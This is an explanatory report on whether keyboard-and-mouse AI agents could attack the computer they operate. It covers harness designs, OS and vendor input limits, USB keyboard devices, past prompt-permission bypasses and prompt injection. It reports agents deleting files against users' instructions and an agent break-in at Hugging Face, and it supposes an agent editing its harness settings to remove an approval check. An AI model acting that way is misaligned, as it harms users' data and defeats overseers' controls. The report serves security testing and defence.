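# Can an AI agent with keyboard and mouse control attack the computer it runs on, and how would one test it?

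## An agent with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a computer as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The model is the same kind of program that answers questions in a chat window. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent by carrying out each action the model outputs and sending back the result until the task is done. Typical tasks are filling in a web form or clicking through a new application to see whether it crashes.

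NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, an article on attacks against AI coding tools, defines such an agent broadly, as any that can act on a machine by itself "with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user". Those permissions make this a security subject, because the agent can in principle delete, send or reconfigure anything the user can, and the operating system usually treats the two the same.

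### One turn of the loop

*Computer use tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists 17 tools that the company's Claude models use to operate a computer. They take a screenshot, zoom in on part of it, click in various ways, drag, scroll, type text, press or hold keys, and wait. None of them opens a file or starts a program directly. To do either, the model has to find and click the right thing on the screen, or press the right keys.

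In the documentation's example, a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. After receiving a screenshot, the model replies with a sentence saying it will open the web browser, then a call to the left-click tool with the coordinates [512, 742], then a call to the screenshot tool. The coordinates are in pixels, measured from the left and top edges of the screenshot the model received. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads the reply, clicks at that spot, and captures the screen again. The harness returns a short "OK" for the click and an image for the screenshot. If the click worked, the new image shows a browser window, and the next turn starts from there. Anthropic calls this repeated process the agent loop. It ends when the model sends a reply with no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of turns.

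OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. The model returns a list of actions, and the harness runs them in order and sends back a new screenshot.

So the model never acts on the machine directly. Every click passes through the harness, which can log it, refuse it or hold it until a person approves. This control is imperfect. A single reply may hold several actions, such as a click, some typed text and a screenshot, and one batch can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put any human check before each action. Coordinates also reveal very little about what a click will do. The point [512, 742] is a browser icon in one screenshot and may be a delete button in the next. Anthropic's sample code for validating a click tests whether the coordinates lie inside the display, which catches malformed clicks but doesn't show what a well-formed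 one will do. A typed command is easier to inspect because its text includes the name of the program it will run.

The model also works from still screenshots and doesn't see what happens between them. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and that it can produce wrong coordinates. The harness can also introduce errors. If it shrinks the screenshots to save space but doesn't scale the coordinates back up, the clicks land in the wrong place. These ordinary faults matter here because a misplaced click is still made with the user's full rights.

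### Three arrangements

How the harness reaches the machine varies, and three arrangements cover the cases of interest.

In arrangement A, software on the same machine supplies the input control, and the agent has no other tool. *Anchor* (2026), a research paper on verifying the work of agents, includes a strict version. Its harness gives the model a single tool named "computer", switches off the coding tools that the underlying agent program normally offers, and blocks any other call. Ordinary Linux utilities generate the mouse and keyboard events and take screenshots on a virtual display, which is a screen that exists only in memory. H Company's *Run the agent on your own desktop* documents the same arrangement on a real desktop, where the agent drives the actual mouse, keyboard and screen of the user's own machine, on macOS, Windows or Linux. An agent with only this tool may still be able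 to run commands by typing into a terminal, the window in which people type commands, if the product's permission rules allow it.

Arrangement B adds a command line, so the agent can send text commands to the operating system and read the text output without using a window. Anthropic's introductory example for developers includes a command-line tool and a text editor alongside the screen tools, and according to Anthropic, Claude typically uses them together. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a finished product of this kind, Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the terminal and can optionally control the screen on a Mac. The agent uses a shell command when one will do the job and uses the screen for applications it can't control any other way, because screen control is the slowest method.

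The two channels in arrangement B can have different limits. Claude Code can run its shell commands in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can read, change or contact. Screen control, in Anthropic's words, "runs on your actual desktop", with access to the applications that the user approves. Calling such an agent "sandboxed" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies the channel, and a test that confines the shell commands but not screen control covers only one of the two.

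Arrangement C runs the agent on a separate computer. A small device plugs into the target's USB port and identifies itself as a keyboard and mouse, while an adapter captures the video signal that would otherwise go to a monitor. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes a version made of three off-the-shelf parts that together cost less than $30. (HID stands for human interface device, the category that includes keyboards and mice.) The target needs no new software and treats the device as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Bigham connected the device to Claude's computer-use mode and tried it informally on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows. The agent managed some steps of simple tasks, such as opening a new note, but did poorly at locating items on large desktop screens. The trial shows that the arrangement works but provides little evidence of how well a current model would do with it.

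Others have built the same thing. *mcp-serial-hid-kvm*, an open-source package, passes an agent's requests to a server that controls the USB and video hardware, and several agents can share one such server. An external keyboard also works in the menus that appear before the operating system starts, when no software harness can be running. The documentation of *HandsOn*, another open-source project, gives this as a reason for using hardware. Bigham notes that the agent would still have to enter the password at a login screen, and that many computers, including Macs, prompt for permission before they accept a new input device.

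"The computer it runs on" here means the computer whose screen the agent reads. The phrase is inexact, because the language model usually runs in its vendor's data centre, and in arrangement C the harness is on a separate computer too. In arrangements A and B, the harness can run on the same computer that the agent operates, so an agent that damages that computer may also damage the logs and limits meant to contain it. In arrangement C, the logs and limits are on another computer, which the target's keyboard does not control.

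### The parts of a machine that can fail

The rest of this report often uses a few terms from computer security. They are easiest to understand in the order they come up when a computer starts.

Firmware is code stored on the machine's own chips. It runs first at power-on and starts the operating system. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It deals with the hardware directly and gives all other programs access to memory, files and devices. Above the kernel, programs run under a user account, an identity that the system checks when a program tries to open a file or change a setting. An ordinary account can change its owner's files. An administrator account can also install software for everyone, alter other accounts and switch off many protections. The depth an action reaches matters as much as the damage it does, because control of the kernel generally gives more power than an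 administrator has, and tampered firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

A virtual machine, or guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel that runs on a real computer, the host. A container is lighter and isolates a group of programs from the rest of the system, but it usually shares the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel may let a program escape the container, whereas a program in a virtual machine would also have to get through the simulated hardware. NVIDIA therefore ranks containers below fully isolated virtual machines for running an agent without supervision. Anthropic recommends either one, with minimal privileges, and its own demonstration version runs in a container.

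A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets someone break a protection the maker promises when the product is set up as documented. An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. A known vulnerability is one the maker is aware of and has often released a fix for, so the danger is mainly to machines whose owners have not installed the fix. An unknown vulnerability is one the maker has not yet learned about, so there is no fix to install. Using a published vulnerability is much easier than finding a new one, so it shows less skill.

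Prompt injection is a different kind of attack because its target is the agent. Someone plants text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page or an image, so that the agent follows their instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's request. The company trains the model to resist these attacks and runs automatic classifiers over the screenshots. When a classifier flags suspicious text, the model receives a prompt to check whether the instruction really came from the user. Anthropic still tells developers to keep their other precautions in place. Every arrangement, including C, is exposed to prompt injection because the agent reads whatever appears on its screen, including text planted by an attacker.

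### Four questions in one

The question is whether a computer-use agent in arrangement A, B or C could do something to the machine that its user did not permit, and whether that would break a protection that the operating system's makers promise to uphold. The machine runs a current operating system, and the agent uses an ordinary user's account.

In everyday speech this shrinks to "can it attack the machine?", and the short form runs four questions together.

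- Reach: what can the agent's tools touch at all? The answer depends on the operating system and the harness. One could settle most of it with a person at the keyboard in place of the model.
- Skill: could this model find and carry out the necessary steps? Only repeated trials can tell, and the answer is a success rate that changes with each new model.
- Cause: would anything make the agent do it? The user might ask for it, planted text might prompt it, the model might blunder, or it might take a forbidden route to a permitted goal.
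- Protection: did the result break a security boundary, or did the system allow the act all along? Here one compares what happened with what the maker promised.

What counts as an attack is a further matter of definition, and it turns mostly on the answers about cause and protection.

In July 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reproduced a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while running in Codex, the company's coding agent. Sottiaux said the losses occurred most often when users had given the agent full access and left the sandbox off (Willison, 2026). He explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that names the user's home folder, but had deleted the home folder itself, which he called "an honest mistake".

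The agent had the reach to delete the files because the user's account has permission to do so. Deleting them took hardly any skill, and doing so was a failure of skill. The cause was an error. No attacker was involved and, according to OpenAI, the deletion was not intentional. The agent also did not break any protection, because the sandbox was off and nothing else blocked its access to the folder. The loss was serious for the people concerned, but a report that recorded only "agent destroyed the user's data" would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the agent can defeat an operating system's defences, even though the statement is true.

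A single different fact can change one of the four answers without changing the other three. If a planted instruction on a web page had led to the deletion, the cause would be an attacker. If the sandbox had been on and correctly set up to protect the home folder, and the folder had still been deleted, the fourth answer would change, and OpenAI would have a vulnerability to fix.

A command line can also make an agent's mistakes harder to undo, even when it gives the agent no rights that the user's account lacks. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop, and by his account it erased 15 years of family photographs. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that the agent had used a deletion command and that the photographs were not in the computer's trash; Davidov later recovered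 them from an online backup. An agent limited to the mouse would more likely have dragged the folder to the trash, where it could have stayed until someone noticed.

The account's technical permissions don't show what the user had agreed to in any of these cases. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a developer's story, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, of a coding agent told to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out a test folder, it followed links that pointed back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them. The account allowed the deletions even though the user had forbidden them. An agent's delegated authority is what the user actually permitted it to do, which is usually narrower than what the account can do. An operating system that checks only the account cannot enforce that narrower limit.

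## What keyboard and mouse control can reach on a computer

An operating system's account checks can't distinguish a person's keystrokes from a language model's. Nearly every desktop computer comes with a terminal, and whoever can type into it can run any command the account permits. So the agent in arrangement A, which has only the screen, mouse and keyboard, can in principle do almost everything the agent in arrangement B can do with its command line. It is slower because it has to read the output from screenshots, but the commands have the same effect.

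Whether the agent can reach the terminal depends on the operating system's rules about simulated input and on the limits the vendor built into the harness. The operating system's rules matter most for places an ordinary program isn't supposed to reach, such as an administrator prompt or the lock screen.

### Typing as a way to run programs

Attackers were simulating keystrokes long before language models could. *Input Injection* (2025), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use, covers programs and physical devices that imitate a user's typing on Windows, macOS and Linux. The criminal group FIN7, for example, used malicious USB devices that posed as keyboards, opened PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, and made it download malware from the group's server. Other malware, already on the machine, waits until the user visits a bank's website, then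 simulates keystrokes in the browser to replace account numbers during a transaction. This second attack doesn't need a terminal because a browser can also run code.

MITRE ATT&CK lists the technique under "Execution", which covers ways of getting code to run. It has a separate heading for privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that the account or process didn't have. The classification also fits agents. An agent that types a command into an ordinary terminal runs it with the user's rights, which it already had when it was clicking on things. The terminal lets it use those rights faster, which matters when a single command can delete thousands of files.

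When Claude Code asks to control a terminal on a Mac, the user sees the warning "Equivalent to shell access". (A shell is the program that runs typed commands.) The same warning appears for VS Code and other code editors, which usually contain a terminal. The warning for Finder, the Mac's file manager, is that it can read or write any file, and the warning for System Settings is that it can change system settings. Anthropic doesn't block any of these applications and lets the user decide whether to allow control.

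Those warnings cover the most obvious cases, but many other applications can also start programs or run small scripts, as spreadsheets do with macros. A rule against typing into terminals therefore blocks only the most direct way to reach a command line. Blocking the indirect ways depends on each application's own safeguards.

The countermeasures in the MITRE ATT&CK entry mostly deal with the effects of the keystrokes. An administrator can use application control to decide which programs and scripts may run, whoever starts them, and can restrict the use of new USB devices. The entry also lists signs to look for, such as an unfamiliar keyboard followed by very rapid typing, or a script that starts when no user seems to be active. An agent that its user installed deliberately may produce some of the same signs, so organisations monitoring for them should expect false alarms.

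### Windows ranks its programs

Before Windows Vista, any program on a user's desktop could control any other program's windows. If a high-privilege program showed a window, a low-privilege program could operate it and might gain the higher privileges. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, described this history in February 2026 as background to its research on a newer Windows protection.

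Since Vista, Windows has assigned each running program a rank called an integrity level. Programs started by an ordinary user normally run at Medium, programs with administrator rights run at High, and system services run at a higher level still. A rule named User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) stops a program from sending input to a higher-ranked program's windows, and blocks all but a few kinds of message to them.

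A harness that the user starts in the normal way runs at Medium integrity. It can operate every other program at that level, including a terminal, but its clicks have no effect on a window that runs as administrator. If the user runs the harness as administrator, it is at High integrity too, and UIPI no longer blocks its input to administrator windows.

Windows also makes an exception for accessibility software, because a screen reader that could operate only Medium windows would leave a blind user unable to work with any administrator program. A flag called UI Access exempts a program from many of UIPI's restrictions. To get the flag, the program must request it, have a digital signature that the computer trusts, and be in a folder that only administrators can change. Windows then grants the flag without showing a prompt, because the user may need the program to answer prompts.

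Like accessibility software, a computer-use harness reads the screen and presses buttons on someone's behalf. If a vendor installed its harness with the Windows UI Access flag, the agent could operate administrator windows. Anyone testing an agent on Windows should therefore record the harness's integrity level and whether it has this flag.

Windows programs normally get administrator rights through User Account Control (UAC), which prompts the user for approval before a program makes system-wide changes. By default, Windows shows the prompt on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't capture or send input to, so an agent in arrangement A can't see or click it. An administrator can set Windows to show the prompt on the normal desktop instead, which leaves UIPI as the main barrier.

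At the prompt, a person signed in as an administrator usually only has to choose Yes, but someone with an ordinary account has to enter an administrator's password. The account assumed here is an ordinary one, so an agent that somehow reached the prompt would still need that password.

#### The research on Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection is Microsoft's attempt to make UAC a security boundary, which the older design was not. When the user approves a program, Windows runs it under a separate, hidden administrator account with its own files and settings, so a program with ordinary rights can't tamper with them in advance.

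Google Project Zero's researcher found nine ways around the feature, and Microsoft has fixed all of them. Five stemmed from UI Access, because Windows raised an accessibility program to High without a prompt but still ran it under the limited user's account. Anyone who could run their own code inside such a program could use its rank to take over an administrator program. Some of these weaknesses were already publicly known as ways around the older UAC. Microsoft had not prioritized fixing them there, and they carried over into the new feature. Microsoft has since stopped running accessibility programs under the limited user's account. The researcher expects this to make further bypasses harder to find but does not rule them out.

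The research shows that the separation between ordinary and administrator programs has had real flaws, some of them in the part of Windows built for software that operates other software. It doesn't show that an agent could get past that separation just by clicking. The five flaws that the researcher explains all involved running specially prepared code. An agent that can type into a terminal can run code like this, but finding or exploiting such a flaw takes a good deal of skill. All nine flaws are fixed on a fully updated machine.

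### macOS asks for permission first

macOS requires the user's consent before one program may operate others. A harness needs two permissions. Accessibility lets it click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording lets it see what is on the screen. Windows has no equivalent step for programs of the same rank. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, a reference page for the Claude desktop app, turning on computer use takes effect immediately on Windows, while on a Mac the user must first grant both permissions.

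Both permissions are broad. The Accessibility permission does not limit a program to particular applications, so any such limit must come from the agent's vendor. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the macOS permissions let Codex see and operate applications, and separate approvals inside Codex determine which ones.

macOS generally attributes a command-line agent's permission requests to the terminal application that started it. Anthropic therefore advises Claude Code users to check that their terminal appears in the Screen Recording list if the permission prompt keeps returning. Once the terminal has this permission, other programs started from it may be able to use it too.

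These permissions would offer little protection if a program could click "Allow" on the prompts that grant them. Mac malware did this for years, so Apple made certain security prompts ignore clicks generated by software. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that macOS High Sierra would still accept a generated click on a prompt designed to reject it. Apple tightened the rules in the next version, Mojave, but in 2019 Wardle showed that malware could get around them by exploiting an exception Apple had kept for some older applications.

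Given that history, a tester should check how security prompts behave on the exact macOS version being tested. Many important changes also require a password or a fingerprint, which a click can't supply.

### Linux has two sets of rules

On Linux, what a harness can reach depends on the display system, the software that draws windows and passes input to them. X11 normally lets any program connected to the display read what the user types into other programs, capture their windows and send them simulated input. It has no ranks like those in Windows and shows no permission prompt. If a terminal with administrator rights is open on the same display, a harness can type into it as easily as into a text editor.

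Wayland, the newer system, is now the default on the main Linux desktops. It places a program called the compositor between the applications and the screen. An application receives only the input meant for it and can't see other applications' windows. A harness normally has to capture the screen or simulate input through an interface that prompts the user for permission. The separation isn't complete, because older applications run through a compatibility layer where they can still see each other's windows and input, as under X11. A program with enough rights can also create a virtual keyboard in the kernel, which the compositor treats like a physical one, but ordinary accounts usually lack those rights.

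Researchers often run agents on a virtual X11 display inside a container because it is easy to automate and reset. An agent that can control every window there faces fewer obstacles than it would on a current Wayland desktop. The result would be valid for the container but would overstate the agent's reach on a typical personal computer.

### Limits that vendors add

Once the user allows a harness to type, none of the three operating systems stops it from typing into an ordinary terminal. The remaining limits come from the agent's vendor.

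Anthropic sorts applications into access tiers that the user can't change. Through the screen, Claude can only view browsers and trading platforms. It can click and scroll in terminals and code editors, but it can't type or use keyboard shortcuts there. It has full control of all other applications, including typing and dragging. So Claude Code's screen control currently can't type a command into a terminal, even after the user has accepted the warning about shell access.

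Claude Code can still run commands through its shell tool, and Anthropic says the tiers steer the model towards the dedicated tool for each job. The restriction also helps security, because the shell tool has its own approval rules and an optional sandbox.

While Claude is working, the harness also hides applications that the user hasn't approved. It leaves the user's terminal window out of screenshots so that prompts in the session can't feed back into the model. Approvals expire at the end of the session, or after 30 minutes in sessions started by Dispatch, Anthropic's feature for assigning tasks from a phone. The user can press Escape at any time to stop the agent. The harness intercepts that key press, so a planted instruction can't make the agent use the same key to dismiss a dialog box.

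Per-application rules can't fully contain an agent, because applications act on each other. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of Claude clicking a link in an email program, which may open Chrome even though the user never approved it. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view but can't stop the link from opening. Claude may also indirectly affect an application the user has put on the denied list by acting through one the user has allowed.

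OpenAI set different limits for Codex. According to the May 2026 version of its documentation, computer use can't automate terminal applications or Codex itself, since that could bypass Codex's security policies. Claude, by contrast, can still click in terminals. Codex also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts. It has more freedom in browsers, where it can operate pages the user is already signed in to, and websites may treat its clicks as the user's own.

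OpenAI wrote those rules when the feature ran only on macOS, so they don't establish what Codex can do on Windows, where support arrived at the end of May. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* now describes computer use as a plugin for the ChatGPT desktop app, with a settings page where the user chooses which applications it may operate. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, an organisation's administrators can turn the feature off or restrict it to selected applications, and members can't override the restriction. For most Windows programs, a rule has to identify the application by its verified publisher and product details, not by filename alone.

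The harness or the vendor's service enforces all of these limits. If the vendor removed them, the operating system would accept the same keystrokes from the same program. An agent that typed into a terminal despite the click-only tier would have exposed a flaw in Anthropic's product, but it would not have broken any macOS or Windows protection. A different harness around the same model may have no tiers.

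#### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork strongly isolates the code it runs but does not isolate its screen control. In the earlier design, the code ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis by the security company Pluto Security, quotes Anthropic's explanation that computer use ran outside that virtual machine. Clicks and keystrokes went to the user's real desktop.

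According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, new tasks on individual paid plans have run since 6 October 2026 in a temporary environment on the company's servers, which can't reach the user's home or company network. Tasks started on users' own computers before that date continue there. The code can reach local files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. By default, Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file.

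Neither of those protections covers computer use. Through an approved application, Claude can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the deletion prompt doesn't apply. Claude must ask before using each application, but Anthropic states that no sandbox separates Claude from what is on the screen. Moving the code to the cloud reduced what that code could do to the user's machine, but Claude could still do everything it could before with the mouse.

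Even products from one vendor can have different limits. Anthropic's instructions for Cowork list trading applications as blocked by default, while its Claude Code documentation lists them as view-only. A test report that gives only the model's name therefore leaves out much of what determined the agent's reach.

### A separate desktop for the agent

Microsoft is building another kind of limit into Windows by giving the agent its own account and desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview version, called agent workspace. The agent clicks and types in a separate Windows session that runs in parallel with the user's, and it has only limited visibility of the user's desktop and limited access to it. Because the agent has its own account, Windows can also distinguish its actions from the user's.

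The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Agents can then request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview builds, the user can allow or refuse this access for each agent, or decide each time. Agents can also use applications installed for all users and open any folder that every signed-in account can open. Microsoft states as a principle that an agent must never have more rights, particularly administrative rights, than the user it works for.

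This affects what the agent can reach more than any of the per-application rules do. A command the agent runs in its own session has the rights of the agent's account, so Windows enforces the narrower limit. But the six folders contain most people's important files, and an agent with write access to them can do a lot of damage without bypassing any protection.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes a developer kit, Microsoft Execution Containers, that extends the idea to other companies' agents. Its session isolation option separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, which Microsoft says mitigates input injection, among other attacks. The first release supports only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop to see or click and so are of little use to an agent that works through the screen.

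These protections also apply only to agents that run in a separate session. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* describes an agent that instead works on the active desktop, where it moves the user's own pointer and takes over the foreground.

### When the keyboard is a separate device

UIPI, the macOS Accessibility permission and Wayland's rules restrict input that a program generates. In arrangement C the keystrokes come from a USB device, so those rules don't stop them. The agent can type into an administrator window that is already open, and it can answer a prompt on Windows's separate desktop, since a physical keyboard has to work there. The captured video also includes prompts that don't appear in a software screenshot.

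Vendor limits are also harder to apply. To enforce a click-only rule for terminals, a harness has to identify which application is in front. Software on the same machine can get this from the operating system. The harness in arrangement C receives only a picture, so it would have to recognise the terminal from its appearance and could get it wrong.

In arrangement C, the agent's external keyboard also works at the lock screen, though the agent needs the password to unlock the machine. A software harness normally can't operate there, but Codex has an exception on the Mac. If the user enables "locked use", Codex installs a component that takes part in the Mac's own unlocking process. OpenAI says that during an active task, Codex can briefly unlock the Mac while covering every display, and that it locks the Mac again if someone touches the keyboard or pointer. Other programs can't use this method.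 On Windows, the user has to leave the machine unlocked for Codex to work.

An external keyboard can reach the firmware menu before the operating system starts, and this menu usually includes settings such as the start-up disk. An agent that changed the start-up disk could load a different operating system, where the installed system's rules would not apply.

The remaining protections require something the agent doesn't have, most importantly a password. Operating systems commonly slow down or block repeated guesses, but a password gives no protection if the user has told it to the agent or left it in a note the agent can read.

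Disk encryption protects files if someone starts the computer from another disk, because the files can't be read without the key. It doesn't protect them once the user has signed in, because the system then decrypts files for any program the account runs. Many Windows PCs also unlock the disk automatically during a normal start, so the sign-in password protects the files from then on.

A firmware password stops anyone who doesn't know it from changing start-up settings, but many home PCs don't have one set. Secure Boot makes the firmware check an operating system's signature before starting it, which blocks unsigned systems but not every alternative operating system. Macs with Apple's own chips have no PC-style firmware menu, and their recovery mode normally requires a user's password to change security settings.

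Someone also has to plug the device in and, on many computers, approve it. Organisations can also block unfamiliar USB devices, as MITRE ATT&CK recommends. Such blocking relies on the operating system, so it may not apply in the firmware menu.

The table compares the three arrangements on a current system with default settings, for an agent that uses an ordinary account, knows no passwords and has no unpatched flaw to exploit.

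| Target | A: input control only | B: input control and command line | C: external keyboard and mouse |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal | Can use it, unless the harness blocks typing there | Has a command line already, possibly inside a sandbox | Can use it; the harness must recognise it from the picture |
| Administrator prompt | Windows: can't see or click it. macOS: protected prompts should reject generated clicks. Linux: may reach it on X11, but needs a password | Same limits on the prompt; a command can request administrator rights but can't supply the password | Can see and answer it, but needs an administrator's password |
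| Lock screen | Normally can't operate it; Codex's "locked use" on a Mac is an exception | Same limits on the screen; commands already running may continue | Can type there, but needs the password |
| Firmware menu | Can't operate it, because the harness isn't running yet | Can't operate it; changing firmware settings from the running system generally needs administrator rights | Can operate it on most PCs, unless a firmware password blocks it |

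## What counts as an attack on the machine

The table of targets shows what an agent can reach with clicks and keystrokes. Whether reaching a target counts as an attack depends on what the user permitted and on the act's purpose.

A workable definition of an attack is an act that goes beyond what the user permitted and aims either to harm the people who own or use the machine (for example, by destroying, stealing or locking up their data) or to get past a protection. Permission counts only if the person giving it had the authority to do so. An employee can't authorize an agent to obtain administrator rights on a company laptop, for example, because only the company can permit that.

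The definition leaves out some events that can look the same in a damage report:

- Authorised use. The user asked for the act or clearly implied it. Someone who tells an agent to erase an old disk and later misses the files on it has suffered a loss but not an attack.
- Accident. The agent exceeds its permission by mistake, either about the facts or about what the user wanted. The model that deleted users' home folders while trying to set up a temporary directory belongs here.
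- Disobedience. The agent crosses a limit that the user stated, in order to get on with the task. An example would be an agent that has instructions to ask before installing software and installs a package without asking.

Disobedience becomes an attack when the agent works against whatever enforces the limit. Suppose the harness refuses the installation and the agent then edits the harness's settings to remove the check. The agent is trying to get past a protection, even though its larger aim is still to finish the user's task. The difference isn't always obvious from a log. A command that loosens a file's permissions may be a routine fix for a failed build or the first step around a restriction, and a tester has to decide which from the steps before and after it.

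An action can count as an attack without malice. *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) uses the word "cyberattack" in its title for a break-in by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. According to a reader's comment below the post, both companies said they had observed "no malintent". Both descriptions can be true. A definition that included malice would require evidence of a model's motives, but a log contains only the model's actions and whatever text it wrote about them.

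An attack also doesn't have to break a security boundary. Ransomware running under the victim's own account can encrypt every document the victim owns without crossing any boundary that Windows maintains. Nor is breaking a boundary always an attack, since a hired tester may escape from a virtual machine with the owner's consent.

### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft's Security Servicing Criteria for Windows lists the separations the company intends to protect and explains which reported flaws it intends to fix with a security update. Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance if a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough to justify an update. By default, it will only consider other flaws for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

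A security boundary separates code and data that Windows trusts to different degrees. The criteria name ten, and five of them matter most for an agent on a desktop computer:

- Kernel: a program without administrator rights can't read or alter the kernel's code and data.
- Process: a program can't read or alter another program's code and data without authorisation.
- User: one user can't get at another user's code and data without authorisation.
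- Session: one signed-in session can't get at another without authorisation.
- Virtual machine: a guest running on Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtualisation software, can't get at another guest without authorisation.

Whether an action counts as an attack depends heavily on the words "without authorisation". Windows allows most contact between a user's programs at the same integrity level, so the process boundary seldom separates an agent from the user's other applications. The session and user boundaries become relevant when an agent has its own account and desktop, as in Microsoft's agent workspace. An agent that broke out of its session into the user's would have crossed a boundary whose flaws Microsoft intends to fix.

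Microsoft also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. The list includes Windows Server containers, because they share a kernel and Microsoft doesn't intend them to hold tenants who are hostile to each other. It also includes the separation between an administrator and the ordinary Windows kernel. Administrators can switch off security features and uninstall updates, so Microsoft treats them as already in control of the machine. When the security company Fortra reported a flaw that could allow privilege escalation, Microsoft declined to call it a vulnerability and cited this entry, according to Dark Reading.

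Microsoft puts the User Account Control prompt in a third group, which it calls defence in depth. These features make an attack harder but have known design limits, and Microsoft doesn't fix bypasses of them by default. It reasons that a bypass alone poses no direct risk, because the attacker must also break a real boundary or trick someone. The group includes two other features that an administrator might well use to restrict an agent: AppLocker, which blocks unapproved applications, and Controlled Folder Access, which protects chosen folders from programs that may be malicious.

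How to class the same result can therefore depend on the account the agent starts from. Microsoft's severity guide for Windows flaws gives its second-highest rating, Important, to a flaw that lets a local user with few privileges gain administrator rights. The guide also states that ordinary processes can't gain those rights unless someone supplies an administrator's credentials through an approved route. An agent that gained administrator rights from an ordinary account without those credentials would have defeated that protection. If the user was signed in as an administrator and the agent only avoided the approval prompt, it would have bypassed a defence-in-depth feature.

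Microsoft also repairs some features that the published list leaves out. The version of 20 May 2026 doesn't name Administrator Protection, but Microsoft fixed all nine reported bypasses of it.

### The argument that the agent is already inside

Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years, regularly answers mistaken vulnerability reports on his blog, The Old New Thing. He files them under a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* about being on the other side of an airtight hatchway, because the supposed attacker must already be inside to start the attack. For example, a September 2007 post discusses a report that administrators can make other people administrators.

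In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023), on his blog The Old New Thing, Raymond Chen assesses a report that editing a program's configuration file could make the program run a command. His method is to ask who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. Only the user who owns the file, or an administrator, can edit it. If the user edits it, the attacker and victim are the same person, who could already run commands without editing the file.

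Several posts on The Old New Thing describe similar reports. In one from 2015, an administrator gains the powers of SYSTEM, the account under which Windows runs its own services. In one from July 2026, someone can disable two security features by changing settings that only an administrator can change. Chen compares this report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside. In another of the 2023 posts, the report consists of a script that deletes all your files if you run it, and Chen sees no vulnerability there. With an agent in place of the script, the report would resemble several press stories about deleted files.

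Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent runs with the user's rights.
2. An act that those rights allow doesn't break a security boundary.
3. A result that breaks no boundary shows nothing about security.
4. So most "self-attacks", in which an agent damages the account or machine it is working on, show nothing about security.

Many demonstrations are not attacks because the agent crosses no security boundary. For example, an agent that runs as administrator and switches off the virus scanner has not found a weakness in Windows. Even an apparent crossing may give an attacker little. Raymond Chen's 2017 post on The Old New Thing describes a supposed bypass of User Account Control that opened an extra copy of Task Manager on the privileged side. The finder never explained what an attacker could do with it. Chen argues that creating something on the far side of a boundary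 matters only if its presence causes harm or the attacker can control it. A tester who sees an agent open an administrator window should check whether either is true.

### Permission for a task

When the user starts the harness in the ordinary way, the agent runs with the user's rights. This is not true of an agent with its own Windows account, or of code that a vendor runs on its own servers. A larger problem is that the user's rights usually allow more than the agent has been authorized to do.

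That authority consists of the task, the steps the task plainly requires, and any standing instructions or approvals from the user. A request to free up disk space implies permission to delete some files, but presumably not family photographs. The limits are often vague because people rarely list everything they would object to. Anyone who calls an act unauthorised should therefore be able to explain why it falls outside the request.

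In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured how much more an account can access than a task uses. They recorded the files and system calls (requests from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file) used in application tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 open-ended desktop tasks. An unrestricted machine made more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files available. An agent and a person doing the same tasks each used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

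The gap suggests that a useful agent doesn't need all of the account's access, but it is a poor measure of danger. Almost every task needs the calls that open and change files, which are enough to ruin a user's documents. Most of the 100,000 files probably belong to the system and its applications, and losing them would matter less to the user than losing a single file of passwords.

Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap by recording what people access when they work in each application and letting the agent access only that. The recordings were incomplete because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't. System configuration and software installation were even harder to cover, since they need irregular and sometimes privileged access across the whole file system. The researchers left those tasks, in which a mistake can disable the machine, to separate rules.

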